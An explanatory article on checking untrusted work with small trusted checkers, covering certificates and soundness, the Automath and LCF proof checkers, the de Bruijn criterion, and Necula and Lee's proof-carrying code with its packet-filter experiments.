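# Untrusted producers and small trusted checkers, from proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

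## How a weak checker can vouch for a strong producer

Programs, mathematical proofs and plans often come from people or machines whose competence and honesty nobody can confirm. One way to use such work safely is to require evidence that a small, well-understood program can check. The checker accepts the work if the evidence is valid and rejects it otherwise, regardless of who supplied it. Logicians and computer scientists have used this arrangement since the late 1960s, first for mathematical proofs, later for software sent between computers, and recently in proposals for making advanced AI safe.

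The *producer* is the person, program or AI system that makes an output and a *certificate*, the evidence for that output. The *checker* is the program that examines the certificate. The *specification* is a formal statement of what an accepted output must satisfy. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the division of labour for ordinary software. A program receives an input and returns an answer with a certificate, and the checker accepts only if the certificate proves that this answer is correct for this input. The user must understand why the certificate proves the answer correct, but can leave it to specialists to understand how the program found the certificate and why one exists for every input.

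*Soundness* means that a checker never accepts a proof of something false or, as Goldreich (2025) puts it in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, that nobody can fool the verifier. *Completeness* means that every true claim of the relevant kind has some certificate that the checker accepts. Both matter, since a program that rejects everything is sound but useless. An incomplete checker makes the user lose some good work, while an unsound one lets bad work in. Soundness also depends on the compiler that translated the checker's code and the processor that runs it. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the checker and what it runs on.

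### Two certificates checked by hand

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A person who tries dividing it by the primes in order will fail twenty-two times before finding one that works. If the claim comes with the certificate "83 × 97", one multiplication is enough to confirm it. 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8,051. This check is the same whether the producer searched for the two numbers, guessed them, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

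The checker must also confirm that both factors are greater than 1, which a programmer could easily forget. Without that step, the checker would accept "1 × 8,053" as evidence that 8,053 is composite, even though 8,053 is prime. Such a checker is unsound, and a dishonest producer needs only one such flaw to get a false claim accepted.

A formal proof is also a certificate. Let A and B be any two statements, and take as given that A holds and that if A holds then B does. In symbols this is A & (A → B). A proof of B takes three lines:

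1. A (the left half of the given statement)
2. A → B (the right half of the given statement)
3. B (from lines 1 and 2)

The first two lines use the rule that X and Y each follow from "X & Y". Line 3 uses the rule that Y follows from X and "X → Y". To check line 1, a program finds the "&" in the given statement and compares the symbols to its left with line 1. For line 2, it compares the symbols to the right of the "&" with line 2. For line 3, it confirms that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3, in that order. The program only compares symbols, so it can ignore what A and B mean and why B is worth proving. It also doesn't have to find the next step, because the producer has already written it down.

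If the given statement is changed to B & (A → B), a producer might conclude A. A hurried reader may well accept this argument if B means "the street is wet" and A means "it rained". The checker rejects it because line 1 is now B, but the symbol before the arrow is A.

Real proofs need more rules than these two, though not many more. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) lists a full set of fewer than twenty rules for predicate logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". A proof may fill several megabytes while the program that checks it stays short enough for a logician to read. This is the idea behind the de Bruijn criterion, which requires software for writing proofs to output them in a form that a small, independent program can check.

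### Why finding is usually harder than checking

Twenty-two failed divisions take little work, but the work grows quickly with the size of the number. The RSA encryption system relies on this because its public keys are products of two large secret primes, which are exceptionally hard to recover from the product. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026 by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. The answer can still be checked by multiplying the factors together once.

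The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more everyday example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up whether the two people in each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

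Complexity theorists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate of moderate length that a program can check in moderate time, where "moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in moderate time without a certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, which Goldreichressed as whether proofs are of any value. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow repeated a long-held belief that the classes differ and that no proof will come in Fortnow's lifetime. An algebraic counterpart, about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, was resolved that autumn. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's computer-checked proof that the two corresponding classes differ.

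So the "usually" in the heading rests on long experience, not a theorem. The arrangement's safety does not depend on it, though. If someone found a fast way to solve every problem in NP, checking certificates would be as safe as before but less useful, since users could work out the answers themselves.

In predicate logic, checking a proof is provably easier than deciding whether one exists. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof, but checking whether a given text proves a given statement is routine. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, points out that some short theorems therefore have only enormously long proofs. Suppose every theorem had a proof no longer than some limit that a program could calculate from the theorem's length. The program could then decide whether a proof exists by trying every text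 up to that limit, which would contradict Turing's result. Since the checker has to read the whole proof, a weak checker helps only where the producer can find a proof of manageable size.

Some properties have no known short certificate. Goldreich gives the example of a small system of conditions on non-negative whole numbers: x + y + z = 2, x − y ≥ 0, 2y + z ≤ 2 and z ≤ 1. The values x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 certify that it has a solution. It is harder to certify that a large system has no solution, because showing that one set of values fails does not rule out the others. Goldreich's earlier primer, also titled *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (2008), reports that it is widely believed that some negative claims like this have no short certificates. This is a problem for safety because safety claims tend to be negative, such as the claim that no input ever makes a program overwrite another program's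 memory. A formal proof can sometimes cover infinitely many cases at once, as mathematical induction does, but there is no guarantee that a short proof exists for a given program.

A checker can verify more kinds of claims if it can make random choices, question the producer, and accept a small chance of error. Suppose a producer claims that no renaming of variables and reordering of equations turns one system of equations into another. The checker secretly picks one of the two systems at random, randomly renames its variables and reorders its equations, and asks the producer which system it started from. A capable producer can always answer correctly if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the scrambled version could have come from either system, so the producer can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds is below one in a million. A more complicated exchange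 of this type can establish that a system has no solution. The limit on the producer's chance of deceiving the checker holds even if the producer has unlimited computing power and the checker has very little.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems imply that, for some sets of true statements, no sound checker can accept a certificate for every statement in the set, however long the certificates are. One such set contains every true statement that a particular program runs forever.

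### The guarantee and its premises

The promise to the user is a conditional. If

1. the checker is sound,
2. the specification says what its users want, and
3. the model of the machine or the world is right,

then every output that the checker accepts is safe, whoever made it.

By the first premise, an accepted output satisfies the specification within the mathematical model that the proof is about. By the third, it also satisfies the specification on the actual machine or in the actual surroundings, and by the second, satisfying the specification is what the users wanted. The argument does not depend on the producer's honesty or skill. Goldreich treats distrust of the prover as the starting point of any proof system, because someone who trusts the prover needs no proof.

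The guarantee holds even if there is tampering in transit. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. They observe that an attacker's changes can escape detection only if the altered program still obeys the host's rules.

The guarantee then depends on the premises. Barendregt, following the computer scientist Hanno Wupper, illustrates this with a square whose corners are the design, the specification, the finished product and the behaviour that people want from it. The first two are mathematical objects, and the last two belong to the physical world. A proof shows that the design meets the specification, but it doesn't establish anything about the physical product or the behaviour people want.

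Soundness can fail in ordinary ways. Engineers building the control system for driverless metro trains in Paris had to prove about 25,000 propositions, so they added derivation rules to their theorem prover. Barendregt reports that where they took no special care, 2 to 5 per cent of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements. The usual defence is to keep the checker simple, and a simple checker can itself be proved correct, as Rizkallah argues in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. This leaves less to trust, but even a verified checker depends on the processor that runs it.

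The second premise is about meaning, and checking cannot establish it. The certificate "83 × 97" proves that 8,051 is composite, but it doesn't help someone who meant to ask about 8,053 and wrote the wrong number into the specification. Mathematicians face the same problem at a larger scale. In *AI solves 50 year old maths problem*, an article about OpenAI's July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, Spencer notes that even when a computer can check every step, people still have to confirm that the statement proved is the original conjecture.

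A proof about a program normally relies on a model in which the processor does arithmetic correctly. In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely found inconsistencies in a calculation and took months to trace them to the Pentium chip rather than the program. The manufacturer set aside 475 million dollars for the recall. A proof that the program was correct would have been valid under that model but would not have revealed the chip's fault.

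### Signatures, tests and reputation

Most software instead comes with a digital signature, which shows that a particular person or company released the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the program does. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), calls this scheme weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people, and the compilers they write, make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. In terms of the conditional above, a signature brings back the premise that the certificate had removed, that the producer is honest and competent. Signing is easier than writing a proof, though, and anyone can sign any program, including the many for which nobody can write a proof.

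Testing examines the product, but only on the cases that someone tries. Barendregt's example is a device with 17 × 17 switches, which has 2²⁸⁹ possible positions, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Testing a sample of those positions can still reveal honest mistakes, since many bugs show up often. But a malicious producer that can predict the tests can supply a program that passes all of them and misbehaves elsewhere. A proof that covers every position rules this out.

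Mathematicians have mostly relied on reputation to decide which proofs to accept. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this sociological validation. For example, most mathematicians have never followed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in detail, and they rely on the specialists who refereed it. The method works fairly well, but it lets some errors through. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, stood for years before anyone noticed the error. Barendregt cites an estimate that a third of mathematical proofs contain real errors, but adds that mathematicians can usually repair them. The method depends on a community whose members mostly mean well and know one another's work, so it does not extend to a stranger's program or to a producer that generates proofs faster than referees can read them.

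The second and third premises came into doubt first, as people extended the idea from arithmetic and memory access to human goals and physical surroundings, which are much harder to write down exactly. The first premise looked the safest of the three until AI systems began to find errors in proof checkers.

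## Proof checkers small enough to read, 1967 to the 1990s

The first program to check general mathematical proofs came from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, where the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing a language called Automath in the late 1960s. Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, trace it partly to a proof that de Bruijn and a doctoral student found very hard to grasp. On a sheet of paper of about half a square metre, de Bruijn wrote the known facts in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, then worked from both ends until they met. The shapes of the formulas determined nearly every step. He realised that a computer could help with such work, and he expected a simple checking program to be far easier to get right than the proofs it checked.

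Automath checked proofs rather than finding them. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* (1991), de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but chooses the topics. He compared a program that checks proofs to a student, who has the easier job but must take in whatever the professor teaches.

### A proof as a typed expression

A *type* labels the kind of thing an expression stands for. Programming languages use types to catch mistakes, such as an attempt to sum the number 3 and a list. In Automath, a statement is also a type, and the things of that type are its proofs, so "p has type P" means that p proves P. This idea, which logicians call *propositions as types*, goes back to the logician Haskell Curry, and de Bruijn arrived at it independently.

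De Bruijn (1980), in *A Survey of the Project Automath*, argued that mathematicians already work this way. Suppose a theorem holds for every real number x such that f(x) > 1. Anyone who applies it to a number q must supply q and point to a proof that f(q) > 1, so the number and the proof are both inputs to the theorem. Likewise, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a proof of "every x has property R" is a function that turns any x into a proof that x has property R.

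Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, give a short example. Let A, B and C be subsets of a set S. "A ⊆ B" abbreviates "for every x in S, if x ∈ A then x ∈ B". Take as given a proof u of A ⊆ B and a proof v of B ⊆ C. This expression proves A ⊆ C:

λx:S. λz:(x ∈ A). v x (u x z)

Here "λx:S" means "the function that takes an x in S", and writing one expression after another applies the first to the second. The checker works outwards from the innermost part:

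1. The two λs introduce x, an element of S, and z, a proof that x ∈ A.
2. u turns an element and a proof that it is in A into a proof that it is in B, so u x z proves x ∈ B.
3. v does the same from B to C, so v x (u x z) proves x ∈ C.
4. The whole expression therefore turns any x in S and any proof of x ∈ A into a proof of x ∈ C. By the definition of ⊆, its type is A ⊆ C, as the producer claimed.

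If the producer had mixed up the two givens and written u x (v x z), the checker would have stopped at v x z, because v requires a proof that x ∈ B and z proves only that x ∈ A.

An Automath text is a sequence of lines, and the checker accepts a line only if it is correct given the lines before it. Most lines introduce an assumption or name an expression, which may be a proof. Authors write axioms as *primitive* lines, which introduce something without defining or proving it. De Bruijn built hardly any logic into the language so that mathematicians of every school could use it. An author can therefore postulate anything, even a contradiction, and the checker will accept whatever follows from it, so readers have to examine the primitive lines themselves.

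The hardest part of the checker's work is the comparison in step 4, where two expressions may look different until someone unfolds the definitions. De Bruijn and his colleagues proved that unfolding always ends in a unique simplest form, so a program can always determine whether two expressions match, but this may take far too long. Requiring authors to write out every unfolding would have made their texts hundreds of times longer. Automath's checkers instead searched for a short route from one expression to the other and reported a difficulty if they found none. In most such cases the author had made a mistake.

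### Landau's book

The first large test was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook that builds up the number systems from the whole numbers to the complex numbers. *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (van Benthem Jutting, 1979) describes translating all of it. The final run, on 18 October 1975, covered 13,433 lines and took two hours, of which checking took 42 minutes. According to Geuvers and Nederpelt, only 26 of the lines were primitive. While the work was in progress, the program could temporarily turn a faulty line into an axiom and go on to check the lines after it. This helped in finding errors, but it made a final run over the complete text essential.

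Even that run left some doubt, because the checker had two shortcomings. Two of van Benthem Jutting's colleagues wrote a new checker, which identified variables by position instead of by name so that two variables could not be confused. It accepted the whole book in April 1977. The complete proofs were on file, so nobody had to translate Landau again. Wiedijk's *A contemporary implementation of Automath* describes a later checker, written in C to restore a damaged copy of the same text.

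Landau's proof that the order of the terms does not affect a sum or product takes 87 lines in German and 365 in the Automath translation. De Bruijn put the overall expansion at perhaps 10 or 20 times, but considered it more important that the factor stayed constant through Landau's book. If it had grown from chapter to chapter, checking advanced mathematics would have been hopeless. By 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk put the factor at about four and the time needed to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook at a week.

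### Theorems that only the rules can make

Storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) recalls that this was a problem in 1972 for Stanford LCF, Robin Milner's proof assistant. Dozens of researchers shared the computer it ran on, which could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps of their proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

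With the steps gone, Milner needed another way to stop a program from declaring a falsehood to be a theorem. He used a protected type. Edinburgh LCF came with its own programming language, ML, in which theorems had the type *thm*. Any code could use a theorem, but only a fixed set of functions, corresponding to the logic's axioms and inference rules, could create one. For example, the function for the rule that Y follows from X and "X → Y" takes two theorems. If one has the form "X → Y" and the other is X, it returns the theorem Y. Otherwise it fails. ML's type checking rejects any program that tries to create a theorem another way.

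Users could then write whatever search procedures they liked. Even a badly designed, buggy or malicious procedure could return a value of type *thm* only if the inference rules had produced that value. It could still fail, run forever or prove an unintended theorem. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) gives an example from HOL Light, a later system with the same design. To prove that 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴, a user types in the equation, and a procedure generates all the elementary inferences. Users have to trust the *kernel*, the small part of the system that contains the protected type and its functions, but not this procedure.

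The two designs divide the work differently:

| | Automath | LCF |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Complete proofs | Theorems, without their proofs |
| What an outsider can recheck | The stored proof, using any checker for the same logic | No stored proof, though an outsider can rerun the instructions that produced it |
| What the outsider must trust | A checker of the outsider's choice and whatever it runs on | The system's own kernel, ML's protection of the type, and whatever they run on |

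In both cases the outsider must also trust the logic and any added axioms. Paulson notes that advocates of stored proofs tend to feel morally superior, although users of Coq, which stores proofs, have many tricks for keeping them small. Rerunning proofs can also be quick. HOL Light proves the basic theorems of mathematics, up to the fundamental theorem of calculus, from scratch in about two minutes each time it starts. But stored proofs suit a recipient who distrusts the sender entirely, because the recipient can write their own checker.

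### The de Bruijn criterion and the size of checkers

This advantage became known as the de Bruijn criterion, which Paulson quotes in Barendregt and Wiedijk's wording as "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". Paulson insists that LCF's protected type is an alternative to the criterion and does not satisfy it.

Long calculations in a proof make the criterion harder to meet. The proof of the four colour theorem involves checking 633 configurations, with millions of cases. If the proof records every step, it becomes enormous. Some systems instead have the checker redo the calculation, which shortens the proof but requires a more complicated checker. Barendregt and Wiedijk defend this approach, arguing that the basic steps of computation are simple. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, suggests a compromise in which the producer adds notes on the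 route the calculation took, so that the checker only has to follow it.

HOL Light's kernel implements ten inference rules and three axioms in fewer than 500 lines of code. Hales estimates that ordinary software reaches the market with about one bug per hundred lines, and that the most reliable software ever written has fewer than one per ten thousand. At the ordinary rate this kernel would have about five bugs, and at the best rate it would probably have none. Hales reports that users of each leading system actually found three to five bugs over 15 to 20 years.

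Pollack counts rules instead of lines of code, because a reader has to understand the logic as well as the program. One version of the calculus of constructions, from which Coq's logic developed, has 8 rules. The Edinburgh Logical Framework has 17. The logic of the proof assistant Nuprl has 108, with several pages of conditions on their use, and Pollack doubts that anything so complicated should count as a formal system. Nqthm, a prover that searched for proofs automatically, was at the opposite extreme from HOL Light. J Moore, one of its creators, once said that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together. During those years, reading the proofs would have been an easier way to be sure of them than reading the program.

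### Is it a theorem, and which one?

Pollack imagines receiving computer files from someone who says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient must settle two separate questions.

One question is whether the files contain a valid proof in the stated logic. A machine can answer this, so the difficulty is trusting the machine. Pollack advises having the original system write out the complete proof and running a simple checker on it. The recipient reads the checker's code instead of the proof, and can ignore the search procedures that found the proof. Running the checker on different computers, with different compilers, guards against faults in any one computer or compiler.

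The other question is what the proof proves. No machine can answer this, because it means comparing a formula with an idea in someone's head. The recipient must read the formal statement, the assumptions behind it and every definition it uses, directly or through other definitions, but can skip the lemmas and intermediate steps. In the 1970s, Van Benthem Jutting already had a tool that could take a theorem in the Landau text and print only the assumptions and concepts needed to understand its statement.

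The recipient has to trust both such a tool and the software that displays the formulas. A checker works on a formula's internal structure, while a person reads characters on a screen, so a sound kernel does not help if the two do not match. Paulson imagines a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with the display. He thinks that designing a proof assistant to withstand such tricks "smacks of paranoia", but it is an ordinary precaution when the producer is a stranger.

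Pollack had hoped that believing a formal proof could be made the same in kind as believing a published one, but he concedes that this does not quite work. Trust in a computer rests partly on physics, which nobody can confirm by thinking alone. A formal proof that the computer and its software are correct would be too long to read, so it would need its own trusted checker. Using a checker to verify itself would not settle the matter either. De Bruijn compared this to a storyteller who insists that the story is true, and recommended asking someone else.

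### The social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known objection to relying on formal proofs. They claimed that formal proofs about programs would never play the part that proofs play in mathematics. On their account, a proof makes a theorem more credible only after it has gone through the social processes of the mathematical community. A machine-checked proof, they argued, cannot gain credibility gradually in this way, and people must believe it "blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They added that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are very complicated.

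De Bruijn agreed with part of this, and in 1980 called human checking "a social affair". Pollack accepts that confidence in proofs has a social origin, but denies that machine-checked proofs are cut off from that social process. People can read a small checker, criticise it, write rival versions and run them on the same proofs. Confidence in the checker then grows gradually, as confidence in a theorem does, and extends to every proof it accepts. The community has to examine the logic and a few hundred lines of code only once. After that, it has to examine only the statement and definitions of each new theorem, instead of refereeing each proof.

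This answers the charge of blind faith, but not the points about complicated specifications and changing programs. A small checker doesn't make it easier to state what a large program should do, and a change to the program may require a new proof. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply published later in 1979, says the paper made some excellent observations. But Lamport complains that it presented only two options, sensible engineering that ignored verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

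Paulson thinks that a small checker isn't enough and that proofs should also be legible. A protected type won't convince a sceptical mathematician, and an independent checker is more code to trust. A proof that states its intermediate claims plainly can convince such a reader without a computer. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the argument won't go as the reader expects. This helps answer Pollack's question of which theorem has been proved.

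Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) says that people can survey some formal proofs but not all, and points to Mizar and Isar, two proof languages designed to be readable. Most formal proofs of the period were very hard to read. Barendregt and Wiedijk reproduce a Coq proof that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, and say that even a Coq specialist would need a computer to follow it.

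## Programs that carry their own safety proofs, from 1996 to Linux in 2026

A computer that receives a program from a stranger has to decide within seconds whether to run it, and if it decides wrongly, its owner can lose data or control of the machine. The risk is greatest in the operating system kernel, which manages memory and devices for all other programs. Applications can run faster if they install some of their own code there, but a mistake in that code can damage everything else on the machine.

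In the mid-1990s, systems that accepted untrusted code usually checked it as it ran. They interpreted it one instruction at a time, or inserted extra instructions to test each memory address before the code used it. Both methods slowed every run. Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University, moves all of this checking to when the code arrives.

### The host's formula and the producer's proof

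The method has five steps:

1. The host publishes a *safety policy*, which says what a program may do on the machine. It consists of a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a *precondition* describing the state in which the host will start the program.
2. The producer writes a program in machine code and uses the published procedure to compute its *verification condition*, a formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy.
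3. The producer proves this formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If it does, the host runs the code at full speed, with no added run-time checks.

The host has to compute the formula itself, because a producer who could choose it might prove something true but irrelevant.

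Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary processor. It works like a real one, the DEC Alpha, except that it tests every address before reading or writing and gets stuck if a test fails. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. Once a proof has shown that every test would succeed, the program will behave the same way on a real Alpha, which doesn't make these tests.

Their first example is a table in an operating system kernel that holds two neighbouring words of memory for each user's process, a tag and a data word. The process may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. In the notation used here, rd(a) means that the program may read address a, wr(a) means that it may write there, and mem(a) is the word stored there. The kernel starts the user's program with the tag's address in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes later. The precondition is therefore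 rd(r0), rd(r0 + 8), and "if mem(r0) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8)".

The user's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. Necula and Lee made the code slightly awkward on purpose, to imitate the work of an optimizing compiler. It fetches the data word and adds 1 before it looks at the tag, and it reuses r0 for a different purpose halfway through. The procedure starts from the last line and works backwards, computing what must hold just before each line for the rest of the program to be safe:

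| Line | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Stop | Nothing |
| 6 | Write r0 to address r1 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | Skip line 6 if r2 = 0 | If r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | The same as for line 5 |
| 3 | Load r2 from address r1 − 8 | rd(r1 − 8), and if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 2 | Load r0 from address r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8), and the same as for line 3 |
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8), rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and if mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8) |

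If a line reads or writes memory, its condition includes the requirement that the access is permitted. If a line assigns a new value to a register, that value replaces every occurrence of the register in the following line's condition. The verification condition is that, for every value of r0 and all memory contents, the precondition implies the condition for line 1.

The proof is short. The condition for line 1 repeats the precondition with r0 + 8 − 8 in place of r0, so the producer only has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because sums on a 64-bit processor wrap around at 2⁶⁴, the host's rules allow this step only if r0 holds a proper 64-bit value, which the full precondition also states.

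Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a language for describing logics. As in Automath, checking a proof in this language means checking a type. Their checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example. They suggested that anyone who distrusted it could easily write another. The host's owner must also trust the procedure that computes the formula, the proof rules, and the description of the processor, which leaves out caches, timing and interrupts.

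### Tampering with the code or the proof

Suppose an attacker deletes line 5, so that the program always writes to the data word. The host's formula now requires wr(r0 + 8) for every tag. The attached proof establishes this only for tags other than 0, so the host rejects the program. The attacker can't repair the proof, because the precondition doesn't grant permission to write when the tag is 0. Editing the proof alone doesn't help, since it must still prove the formula that the host computes.

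If the attacker changes line 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same and the old proof passes, because no condition in the table depends on the number that the program writes. The program no longer does what its author intended, but it still accesses only the memory that the policy allows. The proof therefore protects the host, but it protects the program's users only as far as the policy covers what they care about.

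Necula and Lee support this with a theorem about the imaginary processor. If the verification condition has a proof and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then at every moment the program either has finished or can take another step, so it cannot get stuck at a forbidden address.

### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that checks each packet arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. Filters are a good test of the method because they run inside the operating system kernel, often thousands of times a second. Under Necula and Lee's policy, a filter could read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards, so it always finished.

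They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. A theorem prover they called a toy generated each proof in 5 to 10 seconds. At first it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic, but by the time of the paper it could handle most practical filters without help.

| Filter | What it accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
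| 1 | All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Necula and Lee timed these filters against three rivals on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network:

- The BSD Packet Filter interprets a simple filter language and checks every memory access as it happens. Its filters were about ten times slower.
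- Software fault isolation inserts checks into machine code. Necula and Lee applied it to their own assembly-language filters, so the comparison isolates the cost of the checks. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25 per cent faster.
- Modula-3 is a safe programming language whose compiler adds checks where it can't show that they are unnecessary. Its filters were also slower. Every packet is at least 64 bytes long, which would have made some of the checks unnecessary, but Modula-3's types had no way to express this.

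The proof-carrying filters took longer to start because the host had to check the proof. Filter 4 ran fast enough to make up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took less than half a minute in all three cases.

The comparison with Modula-3 slightly favours proof-carrying code, because it sets hand-tuned assembly code against a compiler's output. The comparison with fault isolation is fairer and, if anything, favours fault isolation, because its filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory even when the packet was shorter. Necula and Lee also wrote proofs for the filters with inserted checks, and the same checker accepted them. The host can therefore accept code made safe by another technique without trusting that technique.

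All four filters were easy cases because they contained no loops. A program with a loop needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of each round and is strong enough to show that the round is safe. The procedure can then treat the loop's body as a separate short program with the invariant as its precondition. Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for internet packets. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They called the need to do so the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically, and warned that long chains of conditional branches could make a proof exponentially larger than its program.

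### Compilers that write the proofs

Programs in a type-safe language already contain much of the information that a safety proof needs. For example, if the language guarantees that a variable always refers to an array, then "this register holds the address of an array" can be part of a loop invariant. An ordinary compiler discards such facts after using them, but a *certifying compiler* passes them to a prover, which can then construct the proof without a programmer's help. Necula and Lee did this for a type-safe subset of C in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*. For each program, their system either produced a proof or identified a possible type violation.

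*A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes how Cedilla Systems extended the approach to Java. Java programs normally travel as bytecode, a portable form that the receiving computer interprets or compiles. Cedilla's compiler turned the bytecode into machine code for Intel processors before sending it, and added notes on how the two corresponded. A second program computed the verification condition, and a theorem prover looked for a proof of it. To the developer, the whole process looked like running any other compiler. The host recomputed the verification condition, checked the proof, and then discarded the proof and the notes.

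Proofs added 10 to 40 per cent to the size of the code, whereas in the packet filters they were about three times as large as the code. The host did not have to trust the compiler or the prover, which mattered because both were still under heavy development. Neither yet handled threads, which let a program do several things at once, or the loading of new classes while a program runs.

### The foundational version

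Certifying compilers made proofs easier to produce but gave the host more to trust. The proofs relied on rules about types, such as "if v is the address of a pair, then the program may read v and v + 1". These rules were part of the safety policy, and their soundness was argued separately on paper, not proved inside the system. An error in one rule could let a dangerous program through even if the checker worked correctly. The rules also fixed how values were laid out in memory, which in effect tied every producer to one language and one compiler.

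In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (1999) proposed that the producer prove the type rules too. In their version, a type is only an abbreviation for a statement about memory. "v is a pair of an A and a B" means that the program may read v and v + 1, that the word at v is an A, and that the word at v + 1 is a B. The rule for reading pairs follows from this definition, and the producer supplies its proof with the program. A producer using another language can define other types, and the host does not need to know about them.

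Appel and Felty also removed the procedure that computes the verification condition. The host's policy instead describes the processor in logical formulas. The formula for a load instruction, for example, specifies that the memory stays the same, that one register receives the word at a certain address, that all other registers except the one that keeps the program's place stay the same, and that the program may read that address. Another formula defines which number encodes which instruction. A program is a list of numbers, and the producer must prove that, wherever the host loads this list and starts it, every state the machine can reach has a permitted next state. Appel and Felty considered the more complicated proofs the right trade-off because the host has less to trust.

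Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, measured how small the trusted code could be. Their system for Sun's Sparc processor had 2,668 lines of it. SpecialJ, the Java system from Necula and Lee's group, had 36,000, and ordinary Java systems had between 50,000 and 200,000. The first web browsers that ran Java had averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their system would have about one security bug and an ordinary Java system between 17 and 67.

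Only 803 of the lines were a program in C, and more than half of those read the input. The other 1,865 lines were the specification:

| Part of the specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of a safe program | 105 |

Anyone examining the whole trusted base would spend most of the time reading a description of a processor. A mistake in that description would be as serious as a bug in the checker, because the checker would be verifying a proof of the wrong theorem.

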